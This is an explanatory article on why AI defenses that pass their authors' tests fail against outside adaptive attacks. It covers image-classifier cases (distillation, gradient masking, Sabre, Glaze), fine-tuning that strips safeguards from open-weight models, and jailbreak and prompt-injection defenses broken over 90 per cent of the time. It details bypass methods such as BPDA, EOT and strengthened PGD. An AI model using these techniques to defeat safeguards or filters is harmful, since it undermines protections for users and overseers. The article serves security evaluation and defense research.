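# AI defenses that passed their authors' tests and failed outside attacks

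## What a defense claim says and who grades it

In AI security, a defense is any change to a model, or to the system around it, meant to stop an attacker from getting a forbidden result. That result may be a wrong label on an image, instructions that a chatbot should refuse to give, or an email that a software assistant should not send. Since about 2016, researchers and companies have published many defenses along with their own test results, and outside researchers have often broken these defenses with attacks designed for each one.

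When a paper or a company reports that its defense held, the result shows only that the attacks somebody tried did not work. How much more a reader can conclude depends on which attacks those were, how well the testers ran them and who decided what counted as a success. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to these questions for image classifiers, after a run of defenses had failed soon after publication. Most of their advice also applies to language models.

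### What attackers do

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a model gets it wrong. With images, researchers usually allow only small changes. The attacker may replace an image x with any image x′ for which D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures distance and ε is the largest distance allowed. Under one common measure, no pixel may change by more than ε. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still labels correctly under every attack tried.

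Chatbots brought two further problems, jailbreaks and prompt injections. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by who is working against whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intent of the model's designer, typically to get harmful text. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user, for example by planting instructions in a web page or an email that the model will read during a task. For both, testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker gets the forbidden result.

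An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Its users can switch off any filter the developer ships with it. They can also tamper with the model, which means changing its weights or internal activations to undo a safeguard (a defense against misuse). They usually do this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank fine-tuning keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction BA, where B has only r columns and A only r rows, so the model runs on W + BA. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 16, the correction holds 131,072 numbers against 16.8 million in W, or less than 1 per cent. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that an attacker who can tamper is strictly stronger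 than one who can only change inputs, since the first can do both.

Some developers try to build the safeguard into the weights. They may filter dangerous material out of the training data, or train the finished model so that it no longer shows some knowledge or ability, which is called unlearning. Tamper resistance is the degree to which such a safeguard survives tampering. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, treats tamper resistance as a requirement for open weights, because fine-tuning can often undo later protections with few resources. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a developer can at most make the work onerous. A claim of tamper resistance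 should therefore state how much tampering the safeguard withstands.

### The threat model

That amount belongs in the threat model, which states what an attacker knows, may do and may spend. The defense is claimed to hold only within those limits. Carlini and colleagues ask for the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and they count the threat model as part of the defense. Without a threat model, either no experiment could contradict the claim or a trivial experiment would.

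An attack must also stay within the threat model to count as breaking the defense. Suppose researchers claim that their defense is robust to changes of size 1.5 or less under one measure of distance. An outsider who fools the classifier with changes that are small under a different measure has learned something useful about the defense's practical value, but has not broken it, because the researchers never claimed it would stop that attack.

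Under the guide, a defender must assume that the attacker knows how the system works, a rule that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret. Carlini and colleagues also let a defender keep a small secret, provided that the defender can easily replace it after a leak and that an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn fresh for each input meet this standard, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtraction.

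This rule leads to the adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one built after the defense is completely specified, by an adversary who uses knowledge of the defense and is restricted only by the threat model. Running well-known attacks with their default settings is no substitute, because their designers tuned them against earlier defenses and a new defense may disable them by accident. In gradient masking, for example, the signal that the attack follows becomes useless while the weak spots remain. According to the guide, there is no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. Yet Nasr and colleagues found that researchers commonly test language-model defenses against a fixed list of old prompts, or against a generic attack algorithm run with little computing power.

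How much an attacker should be allowed to spend is harder to settle. Nasr and colleagues give their attacker ample computing power, and they would not call a defense secure if a cluster of graphics processors could overcome it in a day. That is a sensible standard for a service that is supposed to keep attackers out, but every existing safeguard for open-weight models would fail it. Claims of tamper resistance are therefore claims about how large a budget an attack requires. Even resistance to thousands of training steps may add little protection. Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, though getting suitable training data could be a harder obstacle. Papers also differ in their attacks, threat models and metrics, which *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for standardizing these tests, calls a crisis of evaluation.

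### Upper and lower bounds

Ordinary testing measures how a system does on average, but security depends on the worst case, because an attacker will look for it. Random trials are poor at finding it. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion times, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of showing even one failure.

In symbols, let f be the defended classifier, x₁ to x_N the test inputs, y₁ to y_N their correct labels and A the set of attacks that the testers tried. Robust accuracy is

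R(A) = (1/N) Σᵢ min over a ∈ A of 1[f(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the label is still correct after the attack and 0 if it is not. Because of the minimum, an input scores 0 if any attack in A succeeds on it. Adding an attack to A can turn a 1 into a 0 but never a 0 into a 1, so it can't raise R(A). Let S be the set of all attacks that the threat model permits. Since A is a subset of S, R(S) ≤ R(A). An author's figure is therefore an upper bound on the defense's robustness on those inputs, and the true value may be as high as that figure or as low as zero.

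A small case with three inputs and two attacks:

| Input | After attack a | After attack b | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct (1) | wrong (0) | 0 |
| 2 | wrong (0) | correct (1) | 0 |
| 3 | correct (1) | correct (1) | 1 |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A paper that reported each attack separately would give an accuracy of 67 per cent for each. Robust accuracy is 33 per cent, because an attacker can use attack b on input 1 and attack a on input 2. The guide therefore tells authors to take the minimum for each input, then average, though it adds that in practice the single strongest attack often gives nearly the same answer. A third attack from an outsider would lower robust accuracy to zero if it worked on input 3, but would change nothing if it worked only on input 1. This is why ten near-copies of one attack add little to an evaluation.

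For tampering, the inequality is reversed. Let c(t) be the score a model reaches on a forbidden ability after a tampering attempt t, and let T be the set of attempts the testers made. The highest c(t) in T cannot exceed the highest c(t) among all attempts the threat model permits. The most capability recovered in testing is therefore a lower bound on what attackers can recover.

OpenAI's release of the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025 is a good example. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as it could in biology and cybersecurity, using web browsing for the biology tasks and hacking exercises for cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still performed below o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. This is much better evidence than a test of the unmodified model would have been, but it is still a lower bound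 on how capable the model could become, because someone with better data or a better training method might have got further.

Builders can report much more resistance than outside testers find. Research on defenses often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but Casper and colleagues know of no safeguard that has withstood more than several hundred fine-tuning steps when attacked by a second party. That includes methods designed to resist tampering, such as TAR and RepNoise. One training step usually covers several examples, so the gap is narrower than the raw numbers by an amount that depends on the batch size.

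An attack can also fail because the tester applied it incorrectly, and a bound based on a faulty attack is worth very little. The guide lists checks that expose such mistakes. A larger budget should never make an attack less successful, an attack with no limit on its changes should eventually succeed every time, and doubling the number of iterations should not help if the attack had already run long enough. Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that some ineffective defenses would probably pass every check.

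### WMDP, a common yardstick

Testers often use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) to measure how much capability a tampering attack recovered. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, of which 1,273 are on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on computer security. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions to test knowledge that leads to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms part of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

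Scoring needs no human judgement. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a software package for testing open models, computes the probability that the model starts its response with each of the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the most probable letter as the answer. Random guessing gives 25 per cent. The questions themselves are harmless, so models rarely refuse them, and the score reflects knowledge more than willingness to help.

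Li and colleagues write that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to put that knowledge together into the steps of a plan. They also privately tested two models on 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Each model scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. This is reasonable support for the benchmark as a proxy, though the test was small and run by the benchmark's own makers.

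The makers' check did not address a weakness in the biology part. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, reports that three models all correctly answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions from the answer options alone. Three independent random guessers would all be right on about 20. The wording of the options may therefore help models answer nearly a third of the questions, and a model that has lost the relevant knowledge can still score well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

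In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four open-weight models score 78 to 86 per cent on the biology questions and 65 to 77 per cent on the chemistry questions, which leaves little room for higher scores.

### Designing, running and grading

Every result of this kind requires designing an attack or test, running it, and grading the output. The designer chooses the set A or T, which limits how tight the bound can be. The person who runs the attack can weaken it through poor settings or too little effort. The grader decides whether the attacker got the forbidden result, and both bounds hold only if that decision is right.

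Grading is trivial for image labels but not for free text, which many testers have another language model judge. Rando and colleagues describe three ways this can go wrong. The judge may count any answer short of a refusal as harmful, even a useless one, which makes the defense look weaker than it is. An attack may fool the judge as well as the model, so that a real success is recorded as a failure. And if the defense contains a filter similar to the judge, it will score almost perfectly no matter what gets past both. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

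A result is author-graded when the people who propose the defense or release the model also test and score it. The term does not imply bad faith. People who have spent months building a defense easily come to believe in it, especially once the standard attacks have failed. Carlini and colleagues ask them to change their frame of mind completely at that point and try as hard as they can to break their own work. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen defenses, and the source code for every one was public or available on request, which suggests that their developers had nothing to hide. It criticized how the defenses had been tested and did not claim that the techniques were worthless. Companies also have a commercial interest in a good result, and Casper and colleagues worry that, without common tampering tests, developers have an incentive to satisfy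 evaluations with superficial safeguards.

An evaluation can be partly independent, because different people can do the three jobs. When a developer runs WMDP on its own open-weight model, outsiders wrote the questions and a fixed answer key determines the score, so anyone with the weights can repeat the test. But the developer still decides what to conclude from the score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that higher accuracy on the chemistry questions alone does not show that a model can make weapons. It also finds that the model adds nothing material to biological-weapons capability compared with existing open models, a conclusion the developer reached by weighing several kinds of evidence itself. If the questions or the scoring rubric are also private, outsiders cannot repeat even the grading.

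Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a more mixed arrangement for the company's Inkling models. The company ran internal tests and a fine-tuning study, and gave four outside organisations early access: Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research. The company itself then concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk. Developers and evaluators overlap in academic work too. Li and colleagues introduced the WMDP benchmark and their own unlearning method, RMU, in the same paper, and used WMDP to show that RMU worked. The team behind *The Attacker Moves Second* included researchers from Google DeepMind, and one of the twelve defenses it attacked was a Google product.

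Tests run entirely by outsiders are still uncommon. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues counted one paper that re-evaluated earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. They thought re-evaluation would be worthwhile even if every author followed all of their advice.

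## Attacks built for particular image-classifier defenses

The longest record of outsiders breaking published defenses is for image classifiers. Attackers and defenders mostly used the same few public image sets, so their results are fairly easy to compare. MNIST has small images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes. Pixel values below run from 0 to 1, and ε is the most an attack may change any one value.

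### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed training one network in the usual way and then training a second on the first one's probabilities instead of on plain labels. Each network's last step, the softmax, turns a score for each class into a probability. During training, the method divides the scores by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax, and afterwards it sets T back to 1. On one network the defense cut the success rate of attacks from 95 per cent to less than 0.5 per cent. Papernot and colleagues attributed the gain to smaller gradients. Attackers use gradients to see how the output responds to a small change in each pixel, and distillation had reduced them by a factor of 10³⁰.

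In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the defense blocked attacks only by shrinking gradients. A network trained with its scores divided by T learns to produce larger scores. If an ordinary network scores the right class 6 points above its only rival, the rival's probability is about 0.25 per cent. With T = 20, the gap after training is about 120 points and the rival's probability about 8 × 10⁻⁵³. Computers that store numbers in the common 32-bit format round both this probability and the gradient to zero, so an attack that follows the gradient gets no direction from it.

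An attacker can solve this problem by dividing the scores by a constant again while computing the attack. The division never changes which score is largest, so an image that fools the rescaled network also fools the real one. With this and two other minor changes, Carlini and Wagner made the network give a wrong label of their choice to 96.4 per cent of MNIST images, altering 4.7 per cent of the pixels on average. They concluded that a distilled network resists such attacks no better than an unprotected one.

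### Ten detectors

Other researchers left the classifier unchanged and added a detector to reject altered images. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten such methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. A detector can look excellent if its authors test it only on images made to fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of defenses whose authors tested them with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defense, rose from close to zero in the 2017 study to about a third in 2018 and nearly 100% by 2020.

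Some detectors failed even against attackers who did not know a detector was in use. One method, LID, measures how an input lies among its neighbours. Its creators had tried to evade it and failed. In 2018 outsiders found that it missed adversarial examples on which the classifier was highly confident, even when they computed those examples using only the classifier. LID's creators stressed that they had not meant it as a defense.

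### How a defense hides its gradients

Distillation is an early case of gradient masking. To see how masking misleads a tester, it helps to know how the usual attack proceeds. The attacker picks a loss L, a number that grows as the model gets closer to a mistake, and repeats the step

xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ)))

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker moves every pixel a small distance α in that direction, and Proj pulls the image back within the permitted distance from the original. If ∇L is zero, random or wrong, these steps don't help fool the classifier, and the tester records a failed attack.

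Suppose an image has one pixel, with a value of 0.44, and an attacker may change that value by up to 0.03. The classifier makes a mistake if the value is 0.5 or higher. Without a defense, the image is safe because the attacker can raise the value only to 0.47. A defense that rounds the value to one decimal place before classification makes the image vulnerable, because the attacker can raise the value to 0.46, which rounds to 0.5. PGD, the standard test, misses this attack because small changes around 0.44 all round to 0.4, so the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged.

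*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, gave a general way around such steps, called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the real defense, rounding included, but replaces the rounding or similar step with a smooth function that behaves similarly when computing the gradient. Rounding hardly changes its input, so the simplest replacement is a function that returns its input unchanged. In the example, the classifier's own gradient then points upwards, and two steps of 0.01 bring the pixel to 0.46. The gradient is only approximate, so the attack may need more steps.

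Randomness hides gradients in another way. If the defense crops or resizes each image at random, a gradient computed for one draw may be useless for the next. The attacker wants an image that fools the classifier on average over the draws t, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σⱼ ∇f(tⱼ(x))

Against a randomized defense, the attacker averages the gradient over k random draws at each step, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). A third group of defenses passes the image through a long chain of network evaluations, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker can use BPDA against these defenses or rewrite the problem in variables that avoid the chain.

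None of these methods needs more access than the threat model allows. They remove an obstacle to the search for adversarial examples without changing the defended model.

### Nine defenses at one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried their methods on defenses from papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They excluded two defenses with mathematical proofs and one that assumed an attacker without access to the model, which left nine that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partially, within each paper's own threat model.

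| Defense | Accuracy under the authors' attacks | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (each pixel value becomes a string of ones and zeros) | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend (a generative model cleans the image) | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Image quilting and similar transformations | over 60% | 0% |

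Athalye, Carlini and Wagner partially broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. Their attack succeeded on 45 per cent of images. They found adversarial examples among the images that the network can generate, which a perfect version of the defense would have left unchanged. The actual version found the closest image only approximately, which spoiled some attacks.

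Several of the original papers contained warning signs that a careful reader could have noticed. "Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" reported 80 per cent accuracy against an attacker who used the model's gradients, but only 67 per cent against images computed on a different model. An attacker with more access should never do worse. "Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense", which proposed randomly switching off neurons, tested the defense with a single gradient step computed from a single random draw. Outside attackers averaged ten draws at every step and reduced accuracy to zero at ε = 0.031. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed random resizing, ruled out an attack over many more random patterns as "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation (EOT) does roughly that by sampling, and it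 gave the attackers their chosen label every time, even when they counted only images that fooled the classifier in ten out of ten tries.

### Thirteen defenses with better tests

By 2020 nearly everyone who proposed a defense also reported an adaptive attack on it. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr, Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry tested whether this had solved the problem by attacking thirteen defenses, and they reduced the accuracy of every one. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defenses.

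Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses because each had passed review at one of three leading conferences and illustrated a distinct idea, so the failure of all thirteen cannot be used to estimate how often defenses fail in general. They did report on every defense they first selected, including those that turned out to fail in similar ways. By their account, three of the original papers contained no real adaptive analysis, and the ten that did are more instructive.

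For *The Odds are Odd*, a 2019 detector, the authors adapted their attack but changed the wrong part of it. The detector adds random noise to an image and measures how the class scores change. Its authors expected the scores to stay about the same for an ordinary image and to shift for an adversarial one. They claimed to detect 71.4 per cent of attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Because the noise could interfere with an attack, they also tested PGD combined with EOT, which still had little success.

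Tramèr and colleagues split the detector's statistic into two parts. The first is large if noise often changes the image's predicted class, and the second is large if the model is unusually confident in its label. The detector flags an image when the sum is too large. PGD produces images that the model classifies with unusual confidence, which makes the second part large. Attacks that look for the smallest possible change stop right at the border between two classes, which makes the first part large. EOT makes an image more stable under noise but doesn't reduce the model's abnormal confidence, so the detector kept flagging the defense authors' adaptive attack.

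A successful image has to look average on both parts. The outsiders took an ordinary image x* from another class and altered x until the scores matched:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x*)‖²

where z(x) is the list of class scores for x. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17 per cent of the attempts, or 10 per cent in a more expensive version with ten sources of noise. When the attackers also averaged this new objective over the noise, the detector caught none, which is fewer than the ordinary images it rejects by mistake.

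The second case needed no insight into the defense at all. *Ensemble Diversity* (2019) trains several networks to disagree about the less likely classes, so that one altered image should not fool them all. Its authors tested many attacks and reported 48.4 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. Three of the attacks were near-copies of one another, and the authors had run each for only ten steps. Starting from the authors' own code and trained model, Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack in stages:

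| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| As published | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three random starts per image | 7% |
| A second attack of a different kind | 5% |
| The second attack repeated | 0% |

Changing one setting eliminated nearly half of the reported robustness. The original results already gave some reason for doubt, because the ensemble beat a leading adversarially trained model and nothing in the ensemble's design would explain why.

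Some defenses kept part of their accuracy under attack. *Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (2020) impressed the attackers, who at first expected it to withstand their attacks. They cut one version's accuracy from 30 to 11 per cent and another's from 55 to 37 per cent, and they doubt that anyone could lower it much further. Accuracy with Mixup Inference, which blends each image with random others before classifying it, fell from about 57 to 43.9 per cent, only slightly above the 42.5 per cent that the same model scored without blending.

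Carlini is a co-author of every break described so far, so a small group chose most of the targets. The results are easier to trust because the group publishes its attack code and twelve of the thirteen defense teams acknowledged that the attacks worked. The other team did not reply to the first message.

### Sabre, a fault in the test code

One of the thirteen defenses, based on error-correcting codes, had an arithmetic problem in its program. The program applied an exponential and then a logarithm, which cancel mathematically but lose precision in a computer. Removing them was the first step in an attack that cut the defense's accuracy from 57 to under 5 per cent. Nobody could have found this problem from the paper alone, and the same is true of the problem in Sabre.

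Sabre filters an image before an adversarially trained network labels it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer-security conference, accepted the paper for 2024. Diallo and Patras reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 succeeded 11 per cent of the time against Sabre and 29 per cent of the time against the previous best defense. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) first pointed to results that no correct test could produce. Sabre kept about 93 per cent accuracy at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image uniform grey. On a speech data set, it was 84 per cent accurate without an attack and 96 per cent accurate under PGD.

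The cause was in the test code. The filter was differentiable, so its gradient was available and useful, but the test program wrapped the filter in BPDA, a tool invented to defeat gradient masking. Here the wrapper caused masking by replacing the real gradient with a poor approximation. Carlini changed one line to remove it. Accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 then dropped below 5 per cent, and to zero when the attack ran for 100 steps instead of 7. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also dropped to zero.

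Three more rounds followed within about a month.

- The authors added a step that rounds pixel values, which the paper had not described. They had written their own smooth version of rounding, and a mistake in it made the gradient point away from the adversarial examples. Carlini restored the attack with BPDA, this time where it belonged. On MNIST, where the step reduced every pixel to black or white, the attack succeeded 21 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent in a 2017 study of the rounding alone.
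- In late May they released new code and a trained CIFAR-10 model, with a line that rounded its inputs to eight levels and so set the gradient to zero. Carlini left that line out while computing the attack and put it back for the final test. Accuracy went from 90 per cent to zero.
- In June they removed all rounding. Now PGD raised the accuracy to 100 per cent, so Carlini reversed the direction of its steps with a minus sign, and accuracy fell to 4 per cent. He offers guesses but no explanation for why this works, and the authors would not check his images.

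Carlini reprints the authors' reply to his criticism of their tests. They had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and considered attacks designed against Sabre to be outside the scope of the paper. They said that the filter also removes noise from ordinary images, which would explain better accuracy under attack. They accepted the theory behind the grey-image argument but replied that no particular attack is guaranteed to find such an image. That is true, but robustness means that no such image exists within the limit, so by accepting the theory they conceded their claim that Sabre is robust. They wrote that they had used BPDA only to make sure that gradients were available.

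This account of the later rounds comes only from Carlini. He reports that the authors accepted that the first break reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to zero, and that they made conflicting statements at different times about whether their original experiments included rounding. Four versions of the code are public, so a reader can check each break by changing a line or two, regardless of whether the original experiments included rounding.

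### Glaze, a defense without public code

Glaze is a free program from the University of Chicago that makes small changes to artworks before artists publish them. It is meant to stop people from fine-tuning an image generator on an artist's work to copy the style. Although it doesn't protect a classifier, it relies on the same kind of small, computed image changes that are used to attack classifiers. *Glaze* (2023) reported that mimicry became markedly less successful, with slightly better protection for current artists than for historical ones. VentureBeat gave the claimed success rates as over 92 per cent in normal use and 85 per cent against countermeasures. The Glaze Project keeps the source code closed "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks".

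The first outside attack, IMPRESS, appeared in 2023. The IMPRESS researchers gave their code to the Glaze team, whose own tests with it showed several limitations, as *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports. The Glaze team objected in particular that IMPRESS worked poorly for contemporary artists and that the IMPRESS researchers had relied on automatic scores instead of human judges.

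Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tried to address both objections. They could use the original code for two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. The Glaze team was unable to share its code, so the researchers ran the released Windows program without access to its internals. They fine-tuned a generator on protected works by five historical and five contemporary artists, and asked online workers to compare its images with those from a generator trained on unprotected works. Workers would prefer the images made from protected art about half the time if the protection did nothing, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

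Even before anyone tried to get around it, Glaze did worse than its creators had reported. With a common fine-tuning program, people preferred the images made from protected art 30 per cent of the time. Hönig and colleagues calculated that Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10 per cent. They traced the difference to small variations between their fine-tuning program and the one in the original tests, which the Glaze team had shared with them. Artists cannot control which program a forger uses. A simple clean-up with existing image tools raised the median to 40 per cent, and it worked about equally well on art by historical and contemporary artists (42.2 and 43.5 per cent).

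The judges were lay people, because most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Artists might notice differences that lay people miss, but most art buyers are also lay people.

The Glaze Project thanked the attackers, confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, and released version 2.1 in response. It argued that the clean-up also destroys detail, especially in faces and textured work. The team had first tested its own reconstruction of the attack, but the code that Hönig and colleagues later sent produced better images. Working without the original code can therefore mislead defenders as well as attackers.

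The two sides also disagree about what Glaze is for. The Glaze team compares it to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful although attackers sometimes beat them, and says that artists can treat their images again after each update. Hönig and colleagues reply that anyone who has already downloaded an image keeps the old version, which a new treatment can't protect. They have the better argument on this point. They also warn that false confidence may lead artists to publish work they would otherwise have held back. The Glaze team could still be right that some protection today is worth having, especially since it tells artists that Glaze is not a permanent solution.

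Glaze's closed code made the dispute over its security harder to settle. Carlini could point to the line of code that produced Sabre's numbers, while the two sides in the Glaze case compared sample pictures. Keeping the code closed also did not prevent further attacks. TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025) announced another successful attack on Glaze and its sister tool NightShade, by researchers from three universities.

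### What held up: adversarial training

Two of the nine ICLR defenses survived, and both trained the model on adversarial examples. The stronger one, by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, chooses the network's weights θ to solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

Here ℓ is the loss on an image x with correct label y. The inner maximum represents the attacker and the outer minimum the defender. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each to find a change that raises the current network's loss, and updates the weights on the altered images. The trainer computes new attacks for each batch because the network keeps changing.

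Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced this model to 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 but could not disprove its authors' claims. They believe that it does not hide its gradients, and they note that its authors had themselves run all the standard checks for gradient masking. The other defense's claims also held, largely because its authors had tested it with a strong attack and claimed only 16 per cent accuracy at ε = 0.015. Mądry's method keeps more than 70 per cent at the same limit.

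Adversarial training works only as well as the attack used in it, because the network doesn't learn to close weak spots that the attack can't find. Several defenses that combined adversarial training with another idea ended up worse than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding was trained against an attack that could not cope with the encoding, and an outside attack cut the model's accuracy to 30 per cent. A 2020 defense called k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network, with the stated aim of making gradients useless. Its reported accuracy under attack, with adversarial training, was 50 per cent. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16 per cent by averaging gradients over 20,000 random changes to each image, which smoothed out the jumps in the network's output.

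Even the successful version labels at most 47 per cent of images correctly under attack, and a stronger attack could lower that figure. A similar undefended network labels 95 per cent of them correctly when nobody interferes. Training against one type of change gives only limited protection against others, and in 2018 researchers still found the method hard to apply to ImageNet.

### What held up: randomized smoothing

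A certificate avoids this last problem, because it bounds robustness from below. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version for randomized smoothing in 2019. Take any classifier f. To label an image x, make many copies, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and return the label that f gives most often. Call the resulting classifier g. If f gives label A to noisy copies with probability at least p_A and any other label with probability at most p_B, where p_A is larger than p_B, then g returns A for every image within Euclidean distance

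R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

of x. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Since p_B can't exceed 1 − p_A, one can use the simpler R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) whenever p_A is above one half.

If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, all its noisy copies move with it. Among classifiers that fit the measured probability, the worst one has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its probability of label A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half until d reaches R. Every other classifier in this group gives A at least that probability, so the proof holds regardless of f's internal structure or whether its gradients are useful.

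Suppose that σ = 0.5 and that 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies get label A. Allowing for sampling error, p_A is at least 0.89 with 99.9 per cent confidence. Then Φ⁻¹(0.89) is about 1.23 and R is about 0.61. No change smaller than R can alter the label, even one from an attack that nobody has invented yet. Anyone who has the model can repeat the sampling and recalculate R. The share of test images that g labels correctly with R of at least a chosen distance is a lower bound on robust accuracy at that distance, and this bound does not depend on the authors' skill as attackers.

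However, the guaranteed radius is often small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by 8/255, as in many of the tests above, moves the image by 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, which is outside the certified radius of 0.61. Even if all 10,000 copies had got label A, R would be only about 1.60. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p_A but makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers p_A and the accuracy on ordinary images. Each certificate also requires thousands of runs of the network, and it does not cover rotations or other changes that move the image outside the radius.

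Some defenses have survived outside attacks, but the systems people now use can still be fooled. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran plain PGD on publicly available image models and showed the altered pictures to commercial assistants, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. They had no access to the assistants' weights, so they were much weaker attackers than those Mądry and colleagues trained against. In hundreds of attempts to make six models mistake one person for another or overlook sexual content, they succeeded between 22 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the task. They used techniques known for more than a decade, and they call visual robustness "still largely unsolved".

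## Attacks on jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses

The gradient attacks that broke many image defenses are much less reliable on text, because the attacker has to choose words and changing one word can shift the response unpredictably. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, therefore relied mainly on attacks that write readable sentences. The paper was released in October 2025 and published in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference. Its attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve defenses tested, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

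### Twelve defenses in four families

Three of the twelve defenses add text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text to distinguish it from instructions, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a computer-optimized instruction against jailbreaks. Three others (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks. Four others (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are filters that use a separate model to scan for attacks.

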